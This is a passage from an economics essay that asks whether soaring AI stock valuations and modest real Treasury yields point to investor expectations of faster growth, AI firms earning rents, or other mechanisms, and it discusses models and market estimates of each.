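The size of the gain also depends on how long the larger share lasts. If the share returned to 1% after ten years, the stock would gain only about 7%. Menzly and colleagues assume that every company's share eventually drifts back toward a long-run level, since otherwise some company would dominate the economy. This assumption is reasonable for most industries, and investors who applied it to AI would pay much less for the same expected success. A permanent increase in the share has such a large effect partly because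 the example discounts future shares by only 1% a year, which gives profits a century away more weight than real investors would.

The independence from growth is exact only when γ is 1. The next table shows the 20% case for other values of γ, on the assumption that the faster growth lasts forever once it starts.

| γ | Elasticity | Stock gain without faster growth | Stock gain with faster growth | Rise in the 30-year yield with faster growth |
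|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2 | 78% | No finite value | 0.4 points |
| 1 | 1 | 72% | 72% | 0.6 points |
| 2 | ½ | 62% | 1% | 0.7 points |

When γ is 2, investors value profits in a rich future so little that quintupling the AI firms' share barely makes up for it. If the 10% growth lasted twenty years instead of forever, the gain would still be only about 8%. When γ is ½, payouts grow faster than investors discount them, so their discounted sum is infinite. Real stocks have finite prices, so at least one assumption must fail. For example, 10% growth can't last forever, and investors would demand a premium for the risk.

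In a comment under the appendix by Chow and colleagues, a reader suggests getting around this problem by comparing AI stocks with other stocks. Faster growth raises the discount rate for both, so the comparison should remove much of its effect. In the example, with γ at 2 and faster growth in the AI scenario, a company that keeps a constant share of consumption loses about 12% of its value, while the AI firms gain 1%. The comparison is enough to tell which firms investors expect to win. But the relative gain is only about 15%, far below the 62% that the same larger share would add without the faster growth, so it can't be used to work out how large investors expect the AI firms' share to be.

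### Why a one-in-five chance moves the yield so little

In the example, investors see a 20% chance that the economy will grow more than six times as fast as usual for two decades, yet the 30-year yield rises by only 0.6 percentage points. The rise is small because the bond's price depends mostly on the slow-growth case, as in the earlier thirty-year example.

Take a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years. If growth is certain to stay at 1.5%, the bond is worth $47.24 today, which corresponds to a yield of 2.5%. If the boom is certain, the bond is worth only $8.63, a yield of about 8.2%. With a 20% chance of the boom, its price is

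0.8 × $47.24 + 0.2 × $8.63 = $39.52

That price corresponds to a yield of 3.1%. The ordinary scenario contributes $37.79 of the price, or about 96%. Averaging the two scenarios' yields would give 3.6%, but investors pay a price that averages the bond's values in the two scenarios.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe the same effect in their original post as weighting each scenario's probability by how much people would value an extra dollar in it. Here the 20% chance of a boom has a weight of only about 4% in the bond's price. An investor who read probabilities directly from the yield would badly underestimate how likely the market considered the boom.

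The bond's yield can't exceed 3.24%, however fast the economy might grow in the AI scenario. The bond can't be worth less than zero in that scenario, so its price can't fall below the $37.79 that comes from the ordinary scenario, which corresponds to a yield of 3.24%. A scenario with probability p can raise the yield on an n-year bond by at most −ln(1 − p)/n. For a thirty-year bond, that is 0.74 percentage points if the probability is one in five, and 2.3 points if the odds are even. The same ceiling applies to human extinction. γ makes little difference in the last column of the table above because the yield there is already close to the ceiling.

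An AI boom can at worst make a bond worthless, so a 20% chance of a boom lowers the bond's price by at most 20%. In the example the price falls by 16%, and because that loss is spread over thirty years, the annual yield rises only slightly. A stock's potential gain has no such limit, since the boom could multiply an AI firm's share of the economy by five or by fifty. A modest chance of transformative AI can therefore raise AI stock prices dramatically while long-term yields still look ordinary, even if the same investors, with the same beliefs, set both prices.

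The 30-year real yield at the end of 2026 was probably a little above 3%, close to the example's 3.1%. The match is weak evidence, because the example's 2.5% starting point is an assumption and borrowing or monetary policy could explain the same yield.

The ten-year real yield rose by about a percentage point between March and December, and between May and August it rose at least as much as the 30-year yield. This counts somewhat against the example, in which the boom starts after year 10, because a ten-year bond would mature before the boom began and its yield should not have moved. Either investors raised their expectations for the next ten years too, or something other than a distant AI boom caused most of the increase.

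### What the derivation assumes

The formulas treat the whole economy as one investor whose consumption is total consumption. Andrews and Farboodi explain which parts of the reasoning hold without this assumption. As long as nobody can make a riskless profit from mispriced assets, every price is still the expected value of a future payment multiplied by a discount factor, which measures how much investors value money in each possible future. The link between the discount factor and total consumption is less robust. It holds if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade or insure every risk, because they then trade until everyone values money in each future equally. A worker who can't insure against losing a job to AI may value future money very differently from a shareholder in an AI firm. Models with several kinds of investor can produce fast growth alongside low safe yields.

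The derivation also assumes that one number, γ, describes both how much people dislike risk and how they respond to growth over time. Many finance models separate the two, and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution then determines how growth affects interest rates and stock values. Wachter and Wachter, in a 2026 working paper on AI and growth, set risk aversion at 3 and the elasticity at 1. They expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, but with so much uncertainty that the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

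Finally, the derivation assumes that people value an extra dollar less as the economy grows. Chow and colleagues discuss two reasons they might not. People may care mainly about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, so a boom that enriches everybody would leave them valuing an extra dollar as much as before. Or AI may create new goods so attractive that even very rich people still want more money to spend.

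In the extreme version of either case, γ is effectively zero and the main result reverses. Growth then has no effect on the bond's price, while the stock's value rises in full proportion to future consumption. If investors were confident of a boom, AI share prices would be high and yields would be ordinary. The historical link between expected growth and real interest rates is evidence against the extreme version, but a weaker form of either effect would still make yields less sensitive to growth than the examples here suggest.

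## Could AI firms earn large profits without faster economic growth?

Investors can pay today's prices for AI stocks without expecting much faster economic growth. The profits that would justify those prices are enormous for a small group of companies, but they come to only a few percent of US output. It is less clear where those profits would come from and whether AI firms could keep them in the face of competition.

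### How much profit the share prices require

If a company's payments to shareholders grow at a steady rate, g, each term in the present-value formula equals the previous one multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + k). The whole series then adds up to

V = profit/(k − g)

Here V is the company's value, k is the discount rate, and profit means the cash shareholders can take out next year without slowing the company's growth. At a discount rate of 6% and growth of 2%, a company is worth 25 times its profit.

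AI-related companies gained about $27 trillion in market value between November 2022 and the summer of 2026, according to Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026). Part of that gain is unrelated to AI, since the large cloud companies have other businesses. Zhao Ying's *高盛再谈AI热潮现状*, a Chinese summary of a June note from the bank, puts the gain at $14 trillion for companies that are mostly about AI, or $17 trillion if a quarter of the other companies' gains is included.

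The table shows how much extra profit each gain requires if profits grow by 2% a year. The 7.5% discount rate is the sum of today's real yield of about 3% and the 4.5% risk premium from the earlier examples. The 6% rate applies if investors accept a smaller premium. US output is about $32 trillion a year.

| Gain in market value | Extra yearly profit at 6% | Extra yearly profit at 7.5% | Share of US output |
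|---|---|---|---|
| $14 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $0.8 trillion | 1.8–2.4% |
| $17 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.9 trillion | 2.1–2.9% |
| $27 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 3.4–4.6% |

AI firms sell to the whole world, so world GDP may be the better comparison. Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026) puts $1 trillion at 0.9% of world GDP. At that ratio, the bottom row comes to 1.0–1.3% of world GDP.

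These figures assume the extra profit starts next year. If investors had to wait ten years for any of it, then at 7.5% the first year's profit would have to be about $3.1 trillion, or nearly 8% of US output by then.

AI firms already earn some of this profit. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly net income of $65.3 billion, or $261 billion at an annual rate. Nvidia alone therefore earns between a sixth and a quarter of the annual profit that the full $27 trillion requires. But most of its income is money that other AI-exposed companies spent on chips. These payments cancel out across the industry, so lasting profits have to come from customers outside it.

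A separate calculation, based on investment instead of share prices, gave a similar figure. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs that the large technology companies would need yearly profits of over $1 trillion to keep earning the returns their investors were used to. That is more than double the $450 billion that analysts expected for 2026. The estimate was based on analysts' forecast that the companies would invest an average of $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. The required profit has probably risen since then, because Goldman now projects global AI investment of $1.1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

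Suppose the extra $1.1–1.5 trillion of profit is all new US output and builds up over ten years. Output would end the decade 3.4–4.6% higher than otherwise, which adds 0.3–0.5 percentage points to annual growth. With γ at 1, the ten-year real yield would rise by the same amount. The 30-year yield would rise by less than 0.2 points, because the same gain is spread over three times as many years. Real yields rose by about one point between March and December 2026, which is more than this much growth would require, so bond prices are consistent with it.

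This calculation assumes that AI firms keep all the value they create. If they kept only a fifth and their customers got the rest, output would have to rise by 17–23%. That would add about 1.6 to 2.1 percentage points a year to growth and, with γ at 1, to the ten-year yield. So high stock prices make sense without much faster growth only if AI firms either keep most of the value they create or take profits from someone else.

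### Where the profits could come from

An insurer that pays 100 claims clerks $60,000 a year each would save about $2.9 million a year if AI could do half their work for $90,000. The savings would at first be extra profit for the insurer, but the AI vendor might raise its price to capture some of them. Rival insurers with the same software might also cut premiums until policyholders receive most of the savings.

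The effect on the economy depends on what the 50 clerks who lose their jobs do next. If they stay out of work, the country handles the same claims as before and total output doesn't change. If they find equally productive work elsewhere, output rises by about $3 million a year, even if shareholders collect all the gains. Profits taken from wages therefore leave growth unchanged only if displaced workers stay idle or move to much less productive jobs.

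AI firms can also take profits from other companies, for example when customers cancel a software subscription because a chatbot does the same job. That mostly moves income from one group of shareholders to another. But new products, such as a drug that chemists could not have found without AI, raise output by at least as much as the seller's profit.

The price of AI in the insurer example comes from *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), which found that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labor with about three cents of AI spending. The paper also reports a 20- to 25-fold cost saving, which implies four or five cents. Either way, AI vendors currently collect very little of what their customers save.

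This is a serious problem for anyone who expects the profits to come from replaced wages. If vendors collected five cents for each dollar of labor they replaced and had no costs, they would have to replace about $22 trillion of labor a year to earn $1.1 trillion. That is more than everyone in the United States earns combined, and AI on that scale would transform the economy. To earn such profits without transforming it, AI firms would have to charge several times as much for each hour of work they replace, or earn most of their money in other ways. They may well come to collect more than five cents per dollar, since companies probably automated their cheapest tasks first and could spend far more on AI for harder work.

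Gregor Schubert of UCLA gave a still lower estimate of potential savings, about $1 trillion a year for the AI models of 2023, in a conference session published as the Atlanta Fed's *The Economic Value of Generative AI* (2026). He multiplied each occupation's total pay by the share of its tasks that AI could assist, and then by an assumed 50% productivity gain. AI firms would have had to keep all of these savings to earn what the $27 trillion requires at the lower discount rate. Schubert calls the estimate very rough and expects it to grow as models improve.

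### Which companies have gained from AI

If AI lets employers cut their wage bills, companies with many automatable jobs should gain value when AI improves. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) tested this in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, using the release of ChatGPT. They used a language model to rate whether AI could halve the time needed for each of 19,265 work tasks, and combined the ratings into an exposure score for each occupation. They then estimated the exposure of each listed company's workforce from online employee profiles, and compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth.

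In the two weeks after the release, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by about 5%. Companies with valuable data gained more. In the 2023 version, Eisfeldt and colleagues found a gap both within and between industries. However, financial stocks fell overall, and in real estate the more exposed companies did worse than the less exposed, possibly because investors expected new competitors to replace them.

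Later evidence suggests that the gains came more from lower costs than from higher sales. Mirova's *Generative AI and Firm Values*, an asset manager's summary of the research, reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with 8% fewer job postings and 0.6% lower hourly wages after ChatGPT's release. Both effects were considerably stronger when AI could do a job's core tasks. Dessaint's (2025) *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"* points out that analysts raised their earnings forecasts for exposed companies but not their sales forecasts.

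This is what we would expect to see if profits came out of wages. But the stock result rests on one event and a two-week window, and employers of office workers may have cut hiring in 2023 for other reasons, such as high interest rates. Schubert himself notes that most studies have found fairly small effects on employment so far.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied a longer period, from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured weekly growth in AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of global use. They estimated how closely each company's stock followed that growth. The fifth of stocks that followed it most closely returned 0.6 percentage points more per week than the fifth at the other end.

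That gap is more than 30% a year, which is too much to be an ordinary reward for risk. More likely, investors kept revising their views of which companies AI would help or hurt, an explanation Borri and colleagues also consider. The gap shrinks to 0.35% a week when they account for chip stock returns. Retailers tended to gain when AI use accelerated, while health companies and makers of non-durable goods tended to lose.

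The two studies differ on which companies benefit from AI. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that analytical jobs were among the most exposed to AI, and that companies with exposed workforces gained value in late 2022. Borri and colleagues found that analytical occupations were concentrated in companies whose stocks responded less favorably to growth in AI use. Investors may have thought at first that AI could help companies spend less on analytical work, and later that it could undercut companies that sell that work.

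Software companies face this second risk. *AI Cannibalization Is Hitting Salesforce and Adobe In Very Different Ways* (Sirois, 2026) reports that both companies beat earnings forecasts, yet one lost nearly a third of its value between the start of 2026 and mid-October. But other listed companies can't be the main source of the profits that investors expect from AI. If they were, their losses would have offset most of the AI firms' gains, and the overall stock market would have risen much less since ChatGPT's release.

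The national figures are more consistent with a shift from wages to profits. According to Goldman Sachs, profits' share of the US economy has been rising for some time, recently more sharply, while wages are growing more slowly than in the late 1990s. Zhao reports that households' real disposable income grew about 1% a year over the two years to mid-2026, compared with 5–6% in the late 1990s. Slow income growth gives households little reason to expect to be much richer, which would help explain why real yields are not higher.

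However, a higher profit share during an investment boom is weak evidence that profits will last. In their Goldman research, Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang attribute a substantial part of current profits to the boom. Open Magazine, citing two Goldman reports, describes a windfall for chipmakers and cloud companies but limited measurable gains in earnings and productivity elsewhere.

### Market gains compared with expected AI profits

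Wilson and Chang also estimated how much AI-related profit US companies could expect if AI raised productivity across the economy. In their baseline, those profits had a present value of about $9 trillion, a third of the $27 trillion gain in market value. Seven months earlier, the figures were $8 trillion and $19 trillion, so the gap had grown from $11 trillion to $18 trillion.

LongPort's *Is the market overestimating AI?* explains the assumptions behind the earlier estimate. Goldman expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the next decade. That would leave output permanently about 15% higher, and profits would rise by the same percentage if they kept their usual share of the economy. Goldman estimated the present value of the extra profits at $5 trillion to $19 trillion, so the market gain in November 2025 was at the top of that range.

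The baseline already includes noticeably faster growth, an extra 1.5 points a year. With γ at 1, that would raise the ten-year real yield from 2.5% to about 4%, well above the actual yield in December 2026. To reach $27 trillion through growth alone, the eventual gain in output would have to be about three times as large, or 45%. That would require nearly four points of extra growth a year for a decade and imply a real yield of around 6%, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary yields.

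AI firms could instead get much more than the usual share of the gains, which Wilson and Chang consider the most credible way to justify the stock prices. Zhao describes one optimistic scenario from the June note in which US companies collect half of the world's AI revenue, profits are a much larger share of that revenue than usual, businesses adopt AI faster, and investors use a lower discount rate. The estimated profits come close to covering the market gain only if several of these assumptions hold at once.

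With the $14 trillion count, the gap is much smaller. AI firms would need profits about one and a half times Goldman's baseline, which is well within the range of its earlier estimates. Whether the explanation works therefore depends partly on how much of the rise in the big cloud companies' value is due to AI, which nobody can measure directly.

### High profits and low interest rates before 2020

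These profits are largely rents, meaning profits above what a company needs to attract capital. They usually come from market power or from owning something scarce.

Rents raise stock prices without raising interest rates because investors pay for them in advance. Suppose a company owns the only bridge into a city and doubles its tolls. The bridge becomes worth about twice as much, but anyone who buys it at the new price earns the same return as before. The higher tolls transfer wealth from commuters to the old owners but hardly change total future consumption, so there is no new reason for the safe interest rate to rise.

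Something like this happened across the US economy in the decades before 2020. Farhi and Gourio (2018) compared 1984–2000 with 2001–2016 in *Accounting for Macro-Finance Trends*. Safe real interest rates fell by about three percentage points between the two periods, but the return on companies' capital did not fall with them. Farhi and Gourio built a growth model with market power and the risk of economic disasters, chose its parameters to match nine features of the economy in each period, and calculated how much each parameter contributed to the changes. The table includes Tobin's Q, the ratio of companies' market value to the cost of replacing their capital.

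| | 1984–2000 | 2001–2016 | Change due to market power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year safe real rate | 2.8% | −0.35% | None |
| Rents as a share of income | 7.3% | 12.8% | +5.5 points |
| Tobin's Q | 2.5 | 3.8 | +1.3 |
| Equity premium | 3.1% | 5.3% | None |

Market power accounts for the entire rise in rents, but it did not affect the safe rate. More saving lowered that rate by about 1.2 points, greater economic risk lowered it by 1.6, and slower technical progress explains most of the remaining decline. The 5.5-point rise in rents is also roughly as large as the one needed to justify AI share prices. The comparison is loose, because the rise is measured as a share of corporate income, which is smaller than total US output. Still, a shift of a few percent of output into rents over fifteen or twenty years would not be unprecedented.

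Eggertsson, Robbins and Wold (2021), in *Kaldor and Piketty's Facts*, reach a similar conclusion with more emphasis on market power. They argue that rising markups create pure profits, which raise stock prices. An earlier presentation by Eggertsson and colleagues shows that Americans' wealth grew mainly through capital gains, while the replacement value of productive capital barely changed relative to output. They attribute the fall in interest rates to separate forces.

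Caballero, Farhi and Gourinchas (2017), in *Rents, Technical Change, and Risk Premia*, are more skeptical about rents. They split the return on capital into the safe rate, a risk premium and rents, with an adjustment for the falling price of investment goods. Between 1980–1999 and 2008–2015, the gap between the return on capital and the safe rate widened by about seven percentage points. Even when they gave rents as large a role as their standard case allowed, rents explained only about a quarter of that increase, and the risk premium explained the rest. They could also match the fall in workers' share of income by assuming automation and no rents.

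The studies give different estimates of how much rents grew, but none relies on faster growth to explain high profits. They also show that rents alone don't make interest rates low. For 2026, this means rents can explain why AI stocks soared without yields rising to 10%. Yields depend on other forces, such as saving, risk and government borrowing.

AI companies differ from pre-2020 companies in how they invest. Before 2020, companies invested less relative to their capital even though profits were high, as one would expect when firms restrict production to keep prices up. Farhi and Gourio estimate that the rise in market power reduced US output by about 2%. AI companies are spending very large sums to expand production.

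Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, see this spending as evidence of fast growth. They argue that the five largest US technology companies, which invested $380 billion in 2025, risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in proportion. In their model, the investment makes sense if AI companies expect booms that multiply their sector's productivity by about 2.7. In the resulting scenarios, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030 and ends up as 8% to 39% of the economy.

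Investment is good evidence that managers expect profits, but they would also build data centers to take customers from rivals. Such competition could produce a lot of spending with little economic growth. It can't easily explain why investors have raised the value of nearly all the competing companies at once, because companies that only take customers from each other don't become more profitable as a group. Investors must expect substantial new revenue from outside the industry, and the companies need more of it as they invest more.

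### Would competition erode the profits?

Competition is the main reason to doubt the rents explanation. If a developer charges far more for a model than it costs to run, a rival can offer a similar model for less. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, paying only for hardware and electricity. Competition should therefore push prices toward the cost of computing and give users most of the benefit. Wilson and Chang warn that competition, investment and further innovation could erode AI profits, and that nobody yet knows how well barriers to entry will protect the current leaders.

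The share prices depend heavily on how long the profits last. At a discount rate of 7.5% and growth of 2%, the first ten years of profits account for only 41% of a company's value. If competitors eliminated the extra profits after ten years, AI firms would have to earn about $3.6 trillion a year at the start to justify the $27 trillion. That is more than 11% of US output, and it is hard to see how they could earn that without either much faster growth or a huge loss of income for everyone else.

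One reply is that chips can stay expensive even if models become cheap. If anyone can copy a model but few companies can make the best chips, competition among developers moves the rents to chipmakers. Nvidia's profits suggest this is already happening. An investor who owns the whole AI sector may not care which company wins, as long as something in the supply chain stays scarce. But the high price of chips gives Nvidia's rivals and its biggest customers a strong reason to develop their own.

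Scale may protect the leaders for longer. Training a frontier model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a company with many customers has a lower training cost per customer. Few companies can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and a newcomer would need to expect high prices after entering the market to justify the investment. Yet several giant companies already have the money and the customers, and they compete with one another. Snider told clients that heavy spending and growing competition reduced the chance that all of today's leaders would earn enough to reward their investors.

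Energy is scarce too, since power plants and grid connections take years to build. A company that already has electricity for its data centers can earn rents until competitors secure their own. Those rents are likely to be temporary, and some will go to utilities and landowners, which are not counted as AI stocks.

Stock returns provide some evidence that investors distinguish between expensive and cheap AI. When Borri and colleagues measured companies' exposure using only closed models, the most exposed fifth outperformed the least exposed by 0.52% a week, compared with 0.23% using open-weight models. But the exposed companies are not necessarily AI developers, and customers who choose closed models may simply do more valuable work with them. Bonds may also react differently to closed and open releases. Andrews and Farboodi cite research by Björkegren that found that yields fell around closed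 releases and rose around open ones.

If AI is very productive but competition keeps AI firms' profits low, the benefits would spread to customers. AI stocks could then crash, while real yields could rise because customers would expect to be richer.

### What would confirm or refute the explanation

If the rents explanation is right, AI firms' profits will climb to a few percent of US output while total consumption grows by roughly 2% a year, or slightly more. These firms will charge prices far above their costs for many years, even after rivals release similar models. Unless modest new output covers the added profits, wages' share of national income will keep falling or companies outside the AI industry will lose profits.

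The explanation would fail if prices for AI services fell close to cost and profits shrank across the whole supply chain, but AI stocks stayed high. Investors would then have to be expecting something else or making a mistake. It would also fail if valuations grew too large for any plausible rents to justify. For example, if AI firms' market value rose by $100 trillion, justifying the gain at a 7.5% discount rate would require profits of $5.5 trillion a year, or 17% of current US output. Only an economic transformation or a drastic redistribution of income could produce profits that large.

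Several years of growth at 5% or more would be even clearer evidence against the rents explanation. If real yields were still near 3% once investors expected that growth to continue, something other than rents would have to be holding yields down.

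## Could investors expect faster growth while safe yields stay modest?

In the interest-rate formula, r ≈ ρ + γμ − ½γ²σ², expected growth (μ) is only one influence on the safe rate (r). Investors could expect an AI boom and still lend at low rates if the boom were very uncertain (a large σ). They might also do so if bond buyers expected to miss out on the gains, or if the gains went to people who save most of what they earn. Faster growth could also make the US government a safer borrower, which would lower Treasury yields in particular.

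New goods could also weaken the link between growth and interest rates, as noted earlier. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), adds that existing goods may improve too, as televisions did while getting cheaper. Nobody can measure this effect for goods that don't exist yet.

### Booms that may never come

Wachter and Wachter used their model of AI investment to calculate how risky booms would affect interest rates. Their model assumes that after 2030 a boom has a 4% chance of arriving each year, and that each boom eventually multiplies the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. The sector's average growth rate is therefore 0.04 × 1.7, or about 7% a year, and the whole economy approaches that rate as AI comes to dominate it. But the growth comes in rare jumps, and there is a 44% chance that no boom arrives over twenty years.

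Their main interest-rate result assumes that AI already makes up nearly the whole economy. A boom then raises consumption by 93% at once, which adds about 3.7 percentage points to average yearly growth. With an elasticity of 1, the value of the stock market stays at a fixed multiple of consumption, so shareholders' expected return also rises by about 3.7 points. Risk aversion determines how that increase splits between the safe rate and the equity premium. The table shows the differences between their estimates with and without AI.

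| Risk aversion | Rise in the safe real rate | Rise in the equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 points | 1.72 points |
| 2 | 1.02 points | 2.65 points |
| 3 | 0.53 points | 3.14 points |
| 6 | 0.08 points | 3.59 points |

Stocks pay off most in a boom, when investors would be rich and have little use for extra money. With a risk aversion of 3, a dollar received after a boom is worth only about 14% as much to them as a dollar in an ordinary year. A safe bond pays just as much in the many years without a boom, so investors accept a low return on it and demand a high return on stocks.

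The 7% growth figure includes the full 2.7-fold gain, while the interest-rate calculation includes only the immediate 93%. Using the full gain in the same formula raises the safe rate by only about 0.4 percentage points, because a bigger boom also means more uncertainty.

The elasticity matters much more. In the simplest models, risk aversion of 3 implies an elasticity of one-third, so people also dislike having far more to spend later than they have now. They would try to borrow against their future income, which would raise the safe rate by about 3.5 percentage points instead of half a point.

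The result also requires booms to be rare. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a boom in each of 2029 and 2030, but they use the later 4% chance throughout when calculating interest rates. If AI made up 8% of the economy, as in their most moderate scenario, a 50% chance would raise the one-year safe rate by about 2.5 percentage points. Two years of that increase would add half a point to a ten-year yield. A likely, moderate-sized boom therefore raises safe rates almost as much as it raises expected growth.

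Investors also may not expect 7% growth. Wachter and Wachter infer that figure from stock prices. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 were about 1% of share prices. Adding a 5% equity premium to the 30-year TIPS yield of 2.7% gives a required return of about 8%, so dividends would have to grow by about 7% a year to make up the difference. If stocks are overpriced, this method overstates expected growth.

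The method also leaves out share buybacks, which reduce the number of shares and so can make dividends per share grow faster than total payouts. If companies spend another 1.5% of their market value on buybacks each year, total payouts need to grow by only about 5.5%.

Even if investors expect such growth, the model explains modest yields better than it explains high stock prices. AI stocks can still rise sharply, but only if AI firms take a larger share of the economy, as they do in all of Wachter and Wachter's scenarios.

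### When bond buyers miss the gains

An AI boom could make the economy much larger while many workers become poorer. In Maresca's 2026 model, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe rate falls to near zero. People who depend on wages and can't buy risky assets rush to save, which Maresca calls "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power" (quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*).

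Applying the interest-rate calculation to a single worker shows how strong this motive can be. Suppose a worker has risk aversion of 2 and impatience of 1%, and expects consumption to grow by 1.5% a year. The worker would lend at a real rate of 4%. If the worker also sees a 1% chance each year that AI will cut that consumption in half, the rate falls to about 0.9%. At a 2% chance, the worker would lend even at a real loss of about 2% a year. These small risks lower the rate so much because a dollar is worth four times as much to this worker after consumption has halved.

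But somebody has to borrow what these workers save. Shareholders who expect to become much richer would be happy to borrow at 1%, to spend the money now or to buy more stocks, and their borrowing would push the rate back up. The safe rate can stay low only if lenders refuse these shareholders or the shareholders consider borrowing too risky. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution, the equity premium in Maresca's model rises from 6% to more than 20%, so shareholders must see stocks as extremely risky.

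A premium that large makes high share prices harder to explain. At a safe rate of 2.5%, a 6% premium and 2% growth, a stock is worth about 15 times its yearly payout. At a safe rate of zero, a 20% premium and 11% growth, it is worth only about 11 times its payout. This calculation is crude because it assumes each set of rates lasts forever. Still, AI stocks would need to gain a much larger share of the economy to offset a premium that high.

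The mechanism also depends on who buys bonds. Pension funds and banks hold many Treasuries on behalf of workers, but foreign governments and wealthy investors hold many too, and their incomes depend much less on American wages. If anxious savers dominated, yields should have fallen slightly as AI improved. Maresca found a small negative effect for bonds of every maturity. But real yields rose by about a percentage point in 2026, so other forces must at least have been stronger.

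In an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about interest rates. Maresca assumed that AI would replace all human labor on arrival, and that households would then receive the income from AI labor according to how much capital they owned at that moment. Each household's share is proportional to its capital raised to the power λ. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more income from AI labor, and if λ is 2, it gets 21% more. If λ is zero, every household gets the same amount.

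With λ above zero, each unit of capital carries a claim on future AI income that bonds don't. In Maresca's model, labor earns about 1.8 times as much as capital. Suppose each $100 of capital would therefore bring AI labor worth $180, and a household sees a 5% chance of AI arriving next year. The claim then adds about nine percentage points to the expected return on capital. The household will lend its money only if the interest rate makes up for giving up that claim.

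Maresca estimated the size of this effect using forecasts from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. One-year interest rates rose to 10–16% when λ was 1 and to about 3% when λ was 0. Productivity growth eventually jumped to 30% a year in both cases, so the difference comes from competition for AI income. Without that competition, the one-year rate barely moves before AI arrives, because a one-year loan will probably be repaid before then.

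Households in this race save more to get ahead of one another, but since they all do it, none gains an advantage. Their extra saving also creates more capital, which lowers what each machine or building earns in production. Interest rates stay high anyway because owning capital gives households a claim on AI labor. In most other models, more saving lowers interest rates.

Real yields near 3% are good evidence that no race on this scale was underway in 2026. Investors may think transformative AI is too unlikely or too distant, or they may doubt that ownership when it arrives will determine who benefits. For example, governments could tax the owners and share the income, which would bring λ closer to zero.

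Maresca, quoted by Blockworks, writes that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities." They differ mainly in what worried households can buy. Households that can buy capital compete to own it, which raises interest rates, while those limited to safe assets push rates down. Many American workers can buy stock funds through retirement accounts, but many others have little saved, so the two effects could partly cancel. Ordinary yields would fit this explanation, but the range between the papers allows so many other outcomes that ordinary yields are only weak evidence for it.

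### Saving by the owners of AI

Saving by the winners could lower interest rates too. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, AI takes over work that people used to do, and the income goes to capital owners. These owners value wealth for its own sake and save more as they grow richer. Once their wealth settles at a constant level, the interest rate at which they are willing to hold it is

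R = ρ/(1 + θW)

Here W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how strongly they value wealth beyond what it lets them buy. Suppose ρ is 4% and θW is one-third, which gives an interest rate of 3%. If their wealth triples, θW becomes 1 and the rate falls to 2%.

Usually, each additional machine earns less because companies run short of workers to operate it. AI capital can delay this by also supplying labor. Over some range, owners can therefore accumulate capital without reducing its return, while their saving makes that capital cheaper to finance. Caballero shows that the economy could then settle at either a low or a high level of capital, with a lower interest rate at the high level.

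The drafts differ on how the economy would reach that outcome. In the Caballero draft of 13 May, high AI valuations could be rational, but they would last only as long as investors believed in them. Capital owners' saving lowered the required return, which helped to justify the high prices. This version therefore gave a fairly direct explanation of why AI stocks could be expensive while yields stayed modest.

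By the draft of 11 June, Caballero had changed the explanation. In that version, rational investors keep a low-capital economy at its low level of capital. The economy can reach the high level only if investors overvalue AI capital for a while, which encourages companies to build more of it. The companies' demand for funds raises interest rates during the boom, and the lower rate comes only after they have installed enough capital. In the July revision, Caballero calls the high prices "optimistic" instead of a bubble, but interest rates still rise during the transition.

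The later version fits 2026 better, since AI stocks reached record highs while real yields were rising. It could also produce ordinary long-term yields. If investors expected short-term real rates of 5% for five years of construction and 2% for the next 25 years, the 30-year yield would be about 2.5%, ignoring any term premium. However, bond investors would have to expect the boom to end while stock investors, in Caballero's model, expect unusually high returns to continue.

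In the model, high valuations are temporary even if the investment succeeds. The market value of capital returns to the same multiple of what it cost to build whether the amount of capital ends up low or high, so shareholders who paid peak prices lose money either way. The economy keeps the data centers and the lower interest rate if the correction comes late enough; otherwise it falls back to its old level of capital.

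Caballero's numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, so we can't use them to work out how far yields should rise or fall. The model also has only one interest rate, the return that capital owners expect on their investments, and no separate market for safe bonds, so it can't explain why Treasury yields might be low while the expected return on stocks is high.

In remarks quoted by MishTalk, Fed Governor Lisa Cook said that AI investment may have raised the natural rate, but that this could reverse if well-off consumers later receive a larger share of income. This agrees with Dario Perkins's argument about wages, though neither he nor Cook gives much indication of when rates would start to fall.

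### Safer government debt

Treasury yields can also change because investors reassess the US government's finances. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) start from evidence that yields fall when AI labs release new models, and suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that investors may expect better public finances. The German state-owned bank KfW (2026) summarizes the idea by describing a ten-year Treasury as effectively a claim on the government's future solvency.

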